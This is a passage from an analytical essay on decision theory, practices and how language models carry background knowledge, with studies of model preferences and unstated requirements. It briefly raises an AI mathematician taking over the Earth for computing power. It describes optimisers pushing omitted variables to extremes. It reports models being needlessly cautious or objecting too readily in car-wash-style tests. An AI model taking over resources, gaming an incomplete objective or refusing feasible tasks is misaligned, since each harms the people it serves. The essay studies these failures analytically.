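### Practices without final goals

Peli Grietzer goes further than Dewey or Levi in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay on what kind of reasoning people should want AI systems to have. He argues that rational people have no final goals and instead align their actions to practices. He defines a **practice** as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources for acting. In the practices that make up a good life, he says, actions that do well by the standards will reliably, though not always, lead to more such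 actions.

Grietzer's main example is mathematics, and he draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's account of what makes it good. Tao lists qualities such as elegance, clarity and strong theorems, but thinks the best work is also part of a larger story that produces more good mathematics of many kinds. Grietzer thinks there is no definite answer to whether an excellent proof is then valuable in itself or as a means to later proofs. Mathematicians promote mathematics by doing it well, and he generalises this into the formula "promote x x-ingly".

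The formula changes how one reasons about values. If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, Grietzer concludes that the three belong together and that caring about freedom made sense. Someone else might conclude that freedom was only ever a means to health and comfort. Similarly, people defend pure research by pointing to its useful applications without meaning that these are the only reason to do it.

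The approach works only if the best mathematics is also roughly the mathematics that does most to bring about more good mathematics. Grietzer admits exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for research on condition that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, that very dull calculation would do the most for future mathematics. He therefore limits the claim to ordinary circumstances. How common those circumstances are is an empirical question, and Tao himself warns that a consensus about where a field should go can unbalance it.

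The phrase "among mathematical actions" also matters because it limits the agent's options. Grietzer cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would be willing to commit fraud for it. Someone who promotes science only by doing science does not have fraud as an option. But it is hard to say which actions count as part of a practice. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when picking up a pen, taking the bus to the office or buying amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician is doing it when searching for papers or taking over the Earth for computing power. He thinks practices have natural boundaries that could settle such questions, but does not claim to have found them. In decision-theoretic terms, the practice provides the list of acts, and someone has to judge what belongs on it.

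### Utility for ways of acting

A decision theorist can reply that expected utility theory allows agents to care about how they act. "Proved the theorem" and "stole the theorem" can be different consequences with different utilities. A utility function can fit any behaviour, because one can assign a utility of 1 to the course of action the agent actually takes and 0 to every other. Grietzer accepts this but claims that a function that fitted a practitioner's choices would look unnatural and would need concepts that already combine acts with their results.

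The trick proves too much. A cook who throws every third egg at the wall also maximises a function of this kind, so saying that someone maximises utility would tell us nothing about what they will do. The theory has content only if something limits the utility function before anyone sees the behaviour. Grietzer proposes one such limit himself, for virtues such as honesty and kindness, which he treats as practices that apply in every area of life. The agent gives an act a the value

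U(a) = f(how honest a is) + g(how much honesty to expect from the agent later, given a)

where both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3, and that a teacher has three options:

| | f | g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a blunt report on a pupil | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Write a gentler one that keeps the pupil's trust | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Forge a qualification to get a job with more chances to be honest | 0 | 3 | 3 |

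The teacher gives up a little honesty now for more later, but would never forge the qualification, however many honest acts the new job made possible. An agent that added up honest acts would forge it if the job made enough of them possible. Unlike the trick, this function can be wrong about someone. It implies that no gain in later honesty can make up for a drop in f of more than 3, so a teacher who accepted such a trade would refute it.

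So the reply shows that expected utility can represent a practice. But it adds to the odd acts that Savage's theorem requires and Jeffrey's framework does not, such as one that yields "a prize honestly won" even in a state where the agent could have won only by cheating.

Like the utility function, Grietzer's formula "promote x x-ingly" can guide an agent only once someone has specified the standards of x. A reader of The Gradient objected that if a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula amounts only to "optimize optimization optimally". The standards of x also change. Tao thinks mathematicians should continually update and debate what counts as good mathematics, so a function that fixed today's standards would not describe what they do.

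### Changing goals as learning

The usual way to represent such changes is to treat them as discoveries. On this view the family's values never changed. The family was unsure what it wanted, and found out. The model has one state in which the view matters most to them and one in which company does, and the utilities here include the extra cost of the hill house:

| | View matters most | Company matters most |
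|---|---|---|
| Hill house | 10 | 2 |
| Garden house | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the family first assigns a probability of 0.75 to the view mattering most to them. The hill house is then worth 8 and the garden house 7. If imagining a week in the house lowers that probability to 0.25, the houses are worth 4 and 9. These are the same figures as before, but here only a probability has changed. Bayes' rule produces this change if the family's reaction to the imagined week is nine times as likely among people who care most about company as among people who care most about the view.

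This model also lets us calculate what the rehearsal was worth. Suppose the family thought an evening of imagining had a 0.2 chance of this result and a 0.8 chance of reassuring them and raising the probability of the view to 0.875. In either case the better house would be worth 9, compared with 8 if they decided without the evening, so the evening is worth 1. The family therefore have a reason to draw plans and visit other people's houses before building, which they would lack if they were already certain of their own utilities.

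Treating the change as learning also has implications that could turn out to be false. The family's current probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities they might end up with (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.75), so they cannot expect thinking to shift it towards the garden on average. If they don't care for gardening now but foresee that living with a garden will make them love it, they are predicting a change of taste, which this model does not cover. A Bayesian also reaches the same conclusion when the same evidence arrives in a different order. On Dewey's account, order could matter, because each thing a person imagines strengthens or weakens the habits that react to the next. The family might end up wanting one house if they pictured the suppers first and the other if they pictured the sunset first.

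A defender could say that the order is itself evidence, or that the family was learning about a further preference nobody had listed. Either might be true in a particular case, but a theorist who can add such explanations after every change of mind can fit any change, and the model then predicts nothing. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes a related distinction between modeling preferences that vary over time and explaining why they vary.

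The model also needs the possible preferences to be specified in advance. Suppose the architect mentions a courtyard, and the family finds that it prefers that to either a view or a garden. Neither column contained that preference, so this is another case of unawareness, here about the agent's own values.

It is also unclear whether the family had an existing preference to discover. In the learning model, either the view or company already mattered most to the family. In Levi's model, this may not have been settled, and Dewey thought that deliberating could itself settle it. We could not tell which account is right from the family's own report, because people whose tastes have changed may feel that they have only now found out what they always wanted. An economist who holds the as-if reading can leave the question open and ask only which model best predicts what the family does next. The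 answer matters more to the family, because if it has no existing preference to discover, it has no reason to put off the decision until it knows what it really wants.

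## How pretrained models carry background knowledge

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people have written, an approach Dreyfus did not consider. They are **pretrained models**, neural networks that developers first train to predict huge amounts of text and then adapt to tasks such as answering questions. They can complete sentences about kitchens much as a cook would, although nobody gives them a list of background facts.

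### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the training text is "She smelled the egg and threw it away", and the model has processed everything up to and including "it". If it gives "away" a probability of p, its error is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The model's output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

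Texts rarely say that people throw away food that smells bad, but their writers knew it, and that knowledge influenced the sequence of words they wrote. A network whose weights reflect this regularity is better at predicting the word "away", so training favours it. Background facts therefore get into the weights without anyone stating them, much as a cook's experience of ruined omelettes could be reflected in a utility. False beliefs that people often write down get into the weights in the same way.

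The user's text, or prompt, affects which of these regularities shape the output, even though the weights stay the same. In a recipe, "The eggs were rotten, so she" will probably continue with her buying new ones, but in a story about a terrible comedian, she may well throw them at the stage.

### Attention in three words

Most language models use a mechanism called attention to work out how the words in a text bear on each other. For each token, the network uses learned weights to calculate three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these lists into tables Q, K and V gives

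Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Take the text "old eggs float" and consider the last word. Suppose its query is (2, 1, 0, 0), so d is 4:

| | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Attention weight |
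|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| eggs | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| float | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Suppose also that each value has two entries, one for food and one for age, with (0, 1) for "old", (1, 0) for "eggs" and (0, 0) for "float". The weighted sum is (0.67, 0.24), so the information the network passes on about "float" now includes that the floating thing is food and is old. In a real network, each value has dozens of entries or more, and they rarely have such clear meanings.

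If the text were "red eggs float" and the key for "red" were all zeros, "red" would get a weight of only 0.11. The network multiplies and adds numbers that training has adjusted so that words which help prediction tend to score highly. It has no stated rule that age affects whether an egg floats and colour doesn't. It runs many such calculations in parallel, each with its own learned weights, and feeds the results through many further layers.

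Attention stops Dreyfus's regress of rules in the same way as the smoke alarm, because a mechanism simply responds. It is far more discriminating than an alarm, since its response depends on all the surrounding words. But it still has to process everything in the text. It compares each token with itself and every earlier one, which makes 500,500 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens, and this is practical only because computers multiply quickly. Attention also covers only what is in the text. If the text doesn't mention Tuesday's power cut, the possibility of one has to come from the network's trained weights. Nor does an attention weight measure the value of information, because training rewards the network for predicting text, whether or not a word would change anyone's best act.

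### Examples as evidence

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, that it does so by inferring what kind of document it is dealing with. They call the kind of document a concept, c. The prediction is then

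P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) · P(next token | c, prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Suppose that lists of food in the training data usually give colours (probability 0.8) and sometimes say where to keep things (0.2). The prompt begins "milk: fridge", which has a probability of 0.5 in a storage list and 0.01 in a colour list. The probability of a storage list rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.108, or about 0.93. A second entry, "butter: fridge", takes it above 0.99, so after "eggs:" the model will almost certainly name a place. The prompt has done the work of evidence, and the weights have done the work of a prior.

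Xie and colleagues proved that this works for training data with a particular simple structure, but it is less clear whether it describes large language models. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Fabian Falck and colleagues tested a condition that also applied to the family choosing a house: a Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might reach later. They report that language models violated this condition, and they reject the Bayesian account. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues defended the account in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They trained transformers, the kind of network that uses attention, on mixtures of artificial tasks and found that a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors matched the networks' outputs almost perfectly. One predictor considered only the tasks in the training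 data, and the other considered every task of the same general kind. The Bayesian account therefore seems accurate for networks trained on controlled data and at best approximate for the models that people use.

### Compared with Savage's cook

In Savage's theory, someone has to list the states and acts. A user might tell a language model only that one egg smells odd and breakfast is in ten minutes. That lists neither, but the model may suggest options the user hadn't thought of, because it can supply missing parts of the problem from knowledge stored in its weights.

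A pretrained model's weights also contain its prior, which is as hard to inspect as AIXI's. But AIXI's prior assigns higher probability to shorter programs whatever the world is like, while a pretrained model's prior comes from human writing, which contains a lot of information about everyday things such as eggs.

Savage kept probabilities separate from utilities, so a cook could start to hate washing up without changing any belief about the egg. Pretraining does not separate them. The same weights produce "the egg is probably rotten" and "throw it away", and both are predictions about text. Developers can add something more like a separate goal afterwards. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports training an open model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, then recovering both from its choices on menus that were not used in training. This is good evidence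 that the trained preferences carried over to new cases, though only for choices about risk.

Savage treats two descriptions of the same act as one act, so wording doesn't affect his cook's choice. It can affect a language model's choice because the model receives the description itself. "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are different inputs, just as Blume and colleagues treat them as different tests. Training may lead the model to respond to both in the same way, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

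### Fitting a utility function

One can still ask whether a language model behaves as if it had utilities. When it has to answer with a single label, "A" or "B", its probabilities follow a formula that economists already use for noisy choice:

P(A) = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Here u is the network's score for each label, and a score of 2 for A against 1 for B gives A a probability of 0.73. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that the scores can therefore serve as utilities for that menu, so a fit to a single menu is uninformative. The important test is whether an outcome keeps roughly the same utility when the alternatives and the wording change.

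Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on a large scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked ten times. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², so that

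P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest, circular preferences turned up in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The utilities also stayed similar when the questions were in other languages, had typing errors or followed long passages of computer code.

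In two tests by Mazeika and colleagues, facts about the world affected models' choices without appearing in the question. The first asked about uncertain events without giving probabilities, so the model had to supply them. A larger model's utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was. The second test used 20 small processes in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad result with some probability. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation more closely reflected its likely result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that, for instance, working hard made a promotion less likely.

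Forcing a model to choose may create preferences it doesn't otherwise have. When two outcomes were closely matched, models often picked "A" in both orders, or "B" in both. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders improved their fit. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that that study's main findings did not hold up once they added an option for indifference. They also gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys in 15 countries. Reversing the list of answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

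Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a stricter test. If a model prefers a good breakfast to a free newspaper, it should also prefer a better breakfast to that newspaper. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. Across 16 model configurations, the more attractive version won at least as often at every step in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning had the highest figure, 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the more attractive one 97 per cent of the time.

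One changed answer in 20 is enough to fail this test, and most of the curves followed the right trend, so both results can be true. A utility function can describe the general pattern of a model's choices but miss many of the details. The studies differ on whether larger models do better. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning improved the results of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points but made those of GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse.

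Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think that a model may behave as if it had several consistent rankings and used different ones on different occasions. Suppose it ranks three options A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B, each a third of the time. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three, although every ranking is consistent. One of their seven models showed such a cycle when choosing whom a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking with independent random noise could explain the choices they collected, even when they kept the wording and order fixed.

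This resembles the Bayesian account of prompts, with value systems in place of kinds of document. It is plausible for a network trained on the writing of millions of people who disagree, but it doesn't explain every result. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings to compare city populations, where rival values can hardly be the reason. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, yet its choices also broke the single-ranking pattern, so several rankings cannot be the explanation there.

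A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from its behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, and cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate consistency in models' actual choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites evidence that models often endorse one position and act on another.

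### What a capable agent must have learned

A system's success at tasks may be a better guide to what it has learned than its preferences are. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people use "world model" for many different things, but here it means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state in a Markov decision process.

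The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, every state can be reached from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and at least two acts are available. The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an act. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, although the proof needs this only for a small set of goals.

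The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. Imagine a robot cook that will crack 20 eggs. It can succeed by getting more than k clean breaks or by getting k or fewer, but its first act commits it to one of these. If it commits to "more than 13" when k is 13, but to "14 or fewer" when k is 14, its chance of a clean break must be about 0.7. Anyone who can put enough such goals to the robot can recover this probability from its behaviour, even if its designers never gave it one. The error in the estimate is at most

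√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, this is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201.

Savage's theorem also extracts probabilities from behaviour, but they are the agent's own and may be wildly wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that one may even be able to fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities, and it assumes that the agent is competent, where Savage's assumes that its preferences are consistent. It is also a reply to Brooks, who thought a robot could use the world as its own model. A robot can succeed without an explicit model, but if it succeeds at enough long tasks, its policy contains the information a model would have. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any of this information.

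In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could do most kitchen tasks well enough without knowing how often a pan catches fire. The agent's behaviour may also contain information that the agent doesn't use to plan. Someone has to specify the states before the theorem applies, so it concerns background facts, not the problem description.

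### Whether this answers the older objections

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem, which living things do before they reason. Algorithms, they write, "cannot solve the problem of relevance: they never even encounter it". They use Savage's terms to say that an algorithm exists in a small world, where its code and data formats fix in advance what can count as a problem, whereas an organism lives in a large one. They also hold that something can be relevant only to a being with goals of its own, and that such goals come from being alive and able to die.

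The best reply to the first point is that a fixed format doesn't have to limit which problems can be expressed. People can use an alphabet of 26 letters to describe situations that nobody foresaw when it was invented. A language model's list of tokens is just as fixed, yet given "the cake has sunk and the guests arrive at six", the model can produce a set of options, which looks like a step from an ill-defined situation to a better-defined one. Jaeger and colleagues allow for problems that the rules contain "implicitly", so they could say that training had put this one there. But if "implicitly" covers whatever a trained network does, their claim no longer rules anything out. They would do better to test whether the options are good in situations unlike those in the training text.

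Jaeger and colleagues' second point conflates being relevant to a goal with mattering to the agent. An accountant can work out which receipts affect a client's tax bill without caring about the client or the tax. A decision model likewise needs only relevance to a goal that someone has supplied. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the accountant learned what it means for something to matter by having needs. People may learn it that way, but that doesn't show it is the only way.

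*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) raises a Heideggerian objection that concedes more. It accepts that attention can pick out relevant features without a regress of rules and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve, but objects that networks calculate relevance without caring about anything. Heidegger thought that people care because their time is limited and their choices are their own. Shakeri argues that a network has nothing at stake, so it cannot ask whether it should be optimising at all. One example is a medical program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. In response to the objection that a zebra's brain may also minimise errors, Shakeri says that the zebra does so while living a life it can lose.

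A simpler explanation for the medical program is that someone gave it the wrong objective. Shakeri says the appeal to care is not meant to compete with such explanations. A language model can also produce an objection to the hospital's policy when someone describes it. Shakeri could fairly reply that producing an objection is not the same as being troubled by one. But in that case the network would lack an attitude towards the facts, and it could still represent and use the facts themselves.

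Shakeri also objects that attention weights must add up to 1, so the softmax puts everything on a single scale and leaves no room for things that cannot be compared. This seems to confuse how much influence a word has, which attention weights determine, with how valuable the thing it describes is. A network can process a sentence about a family torn between a view and their friends without ranking the two.

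Other philosophers are more willing to credit language models with knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding (2025) argues that they can have **tacit knowledge** as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his definition. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if it uses the same internal state in every case the rule covers. For example, two networks might both predict that milk, fish and eggs will spoil in a warm kitchen, one by storing three unrelated answers and the other by using a single internal state for all three. Only the second tacitly knows that warmth spoils fresh food, although neither stores that rule as a sentence.

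A sceptic can reply that a model may meet the condition for some rules but fail it for many others. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to reworded questions changed too, as we would expect if those answers depended on a shared internal state. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often fail to change a model's answers about other facts that follow from the new one. The models that Ajayi and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, since the way they ranked versions of an outcome often didn't carry over to other comparisons.

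Tacit knowledge of a rule also differs from know-how. A language model might tacitly know how eggshells break but have no means of breaking one. Its skill is writing, and it produces grammatical sentences without consulting a stated rule of grammar, much as a practised cook cracks an egg without thinking about how.

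## How well learned systems act on what nobody states

A person who asks for an omelette also wants the stove off afterwards and the plates unbroken, but rarely says so. A machine may fail to meet such unstated requirements because it lacks some piece of knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. These failures can look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires a separate check of whether the machine has the knowledge, for example by asking it a direct question. An agent that maximises a written objective can also fail because nothing in the objective counts against breaking plates, even if the agent has the relevant knowledge.

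### Variables that the objective leaves out

Savage assigns utilities to whole consequences, so they cover everything the cook cares about. In practice, whoever writes an agent's objective can mention only some of those things. Leaving the stove out of the omelette table did no harm, because none of the three acts affected the stove. Omissions become a problem when the agent can change the omitted variable. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often set such variables to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about any of them.

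*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the problem formally. The world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The agent's objective depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so eventually the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The paper proves that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could get a better score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

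Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being (the starting values are illustrative):

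| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective and the utility both rise until the middle row. After that, the objective keeps rising while utility falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains in other attributes cannot make up for its fall indefinitely.

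The result depends on the attributes competing for resources, and often they don't. A robot crossing a room gains nothing by breaking a vase unless the vase is in its way. The designers could also change the objective when they reach the middle row, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, regular updates of this kind can leave people better off. But someone would have to notice that diversity was falling and care enough to add it to the objective.

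### Reading preferences from a room

In 2019 researchers proposed a way for a robot to fill in some omitted preferences without asking anyone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually arranged a home to suit themselves before a robot arrives. They imagine Alice, who tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is unbroken although Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it. Their method turns this inference into a calculation:

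1. The programmer lists features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. A reward function gives each feature a weight.
2. For any set of weights, the program predicts how Alice would act, assuming that she usually chooses acts with a higher long-run reward but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of T steps that would leave the room as the robot finds it.
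4. It adjusts the weights to make this total as high as possible, taking into account a prior over the weights.
5. It combines the resulting reward function with the instruction Alice gave, and the robot plans accordingly.

A simpler calculation shows why the unbroken vase is evidence. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 0.8 chance of leaving it intact each time they cross the room, and a person who cares has a 0.99 chance. If Alice is equally likely to be either kind of person, one safe crossing raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.55. Ten safe crossings raise it to 0.89.

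Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. The robot went round the vase. In another world it had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket that had started empty and went on to pick more. Penalising the robot for changing things could protect the vase but could not make it pick apples. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase's survival was then no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. The robot failed because it lacked knowledge of her preferences. It could predict that the vase would break but had no reason to think that she would mind.

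The programmer also had to supply a great deal of background. The program needed the effects of every act and a world small enough for it to list all the states. It could put a weight on broken vases only because the programmer had listed them as a feature. Overestimating T, the time Alice has been in the room, strengthens the evidence about the vase but makes her two apples seem to show that she hardly wants any. Shah and colleagues also point out that people value some things they did not bring about, such as oxygen in the air.

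### A test based on two old problems

A language model has less need to infer from the state of a room that people dislike broken vases, because many of its training texts imply it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to measure whether models use such knowledge, with one prompt for the frame problem and one for the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols in a machine can have meaning for the machine itself.

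In the frame problem test, the model acts as a city guide and receives a list of ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing, an apartment building that could collapse and mimosa in bloom. It must identify which facts affect the route to the library, then revise the route when a path closes and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum. In the symbol grounding test, it answers questions about an invented object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light.

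Oka gave both prompts, without examples, to 12 models, one of them in two versions, and ran each prompt five times. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria, for a maximum of 60 points. Some of the average scores were:

| | Frame problem | Symbol grounding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
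| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi-1 | 0 | 0 |

Oka concludes that some of these models are beginning to give substantial answers to both problems. The frame problem test is too easy to support this conclusion. Dennett's robots failed because nobody had told them which of countless facts to consider, whereas Oka's prompt supplies ten facts and asks the model to sort them. The kluben prompt rewards creative writing about a description, and the model never encounters anything the word could refer to. The grading is also weak, because ChatGPT-4o marked its own answers along with the others and no human checked the marks, though Oka acknowledges the need for human graders. Some of the smallest models gave no usable answer, so we can't tell whether they lacked a particular piece of knowledge or failed to apply it.

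### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that all four recommended walking. They overlooked that the car has to be there. In Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 11 models answered correctly on a single try, but only five did so ten times out of ten. Those five included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

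A model can get this question right without considering the car, if it tends to recommend driving anyway. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each pair an unstated fact rules out the tempting answer, and in the other a change of a few words removes that fact. Changing a couch to a lamp, for instance, means that a person can carry it. A model that takes the hidden fact into account should change its answer. These are the proportions of trials in which some of the ten models chose the more cautious option, such as driving:

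| | Hidden fact applies | Hidden fact removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

A model that always recommended driving would score perfectly in the first column, but its difference would be zero. All ten models were more likely to be needlessly cautious than to miss a fact that applied. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the raters mostly agreed. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, choosing correctly in 73 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent or more for other kinds of hidden fact. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46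 per cent of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking or driving. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas distance would make no difference to a model that treated the car's presence as a requirement. The need for the car only added a roughly constant push towards driving. In six models this push was too weak over short distances, and the answer switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

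In a decision table, walking to the car wash would have a low utility at any distance, because the car stays dirty. The six models answered as if leaving the car behind were a small drawback that the convenience of a short walk could outweigh. The relevant knowledge affected every model's answer, but it had too little influence.

Other evidence supports this. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when its prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts like those in commercial products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The weights were the same throughout, so the model must have had the knowledge in the trials it failed. This is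 strong evidence, though only about one model and one question.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as written, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests included numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. A model succeeded if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to provide a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 54.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5 per cent and MiniMax M2.7 8.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had made a model fail, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 date from April 2026, and later models may do better.

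Many of the answers mentioned the problem and then provided a plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this for 44.0 per cent of the requests and succeeded on 27.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked about the underlying fact again, without the original task. All four models got more than 90 per cent of these cases right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. That conclusion nearly follows from the choice of cases, because the models had already mentioned the problem in them. The re-questioning did not cover the requests where a model carried on without mentioning the problem, which made up 31.1 per cent of the total for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.0 per cent for MiniMax M2.7. Some of those failures could be due to missing knowledge.

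The two studies also disagree about remedies. Wu and colleagues report that telling a model to first check whether a task is feasible raised its score substantially. But all their requests are impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models and scored both versions of each question. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved the difference between the versions, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions mainly increased how often it was unnecessarily cautious. Such a prompt can make a model object more readily without making it better at recognising when an objection applies.

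### Requirements the user did not spell out

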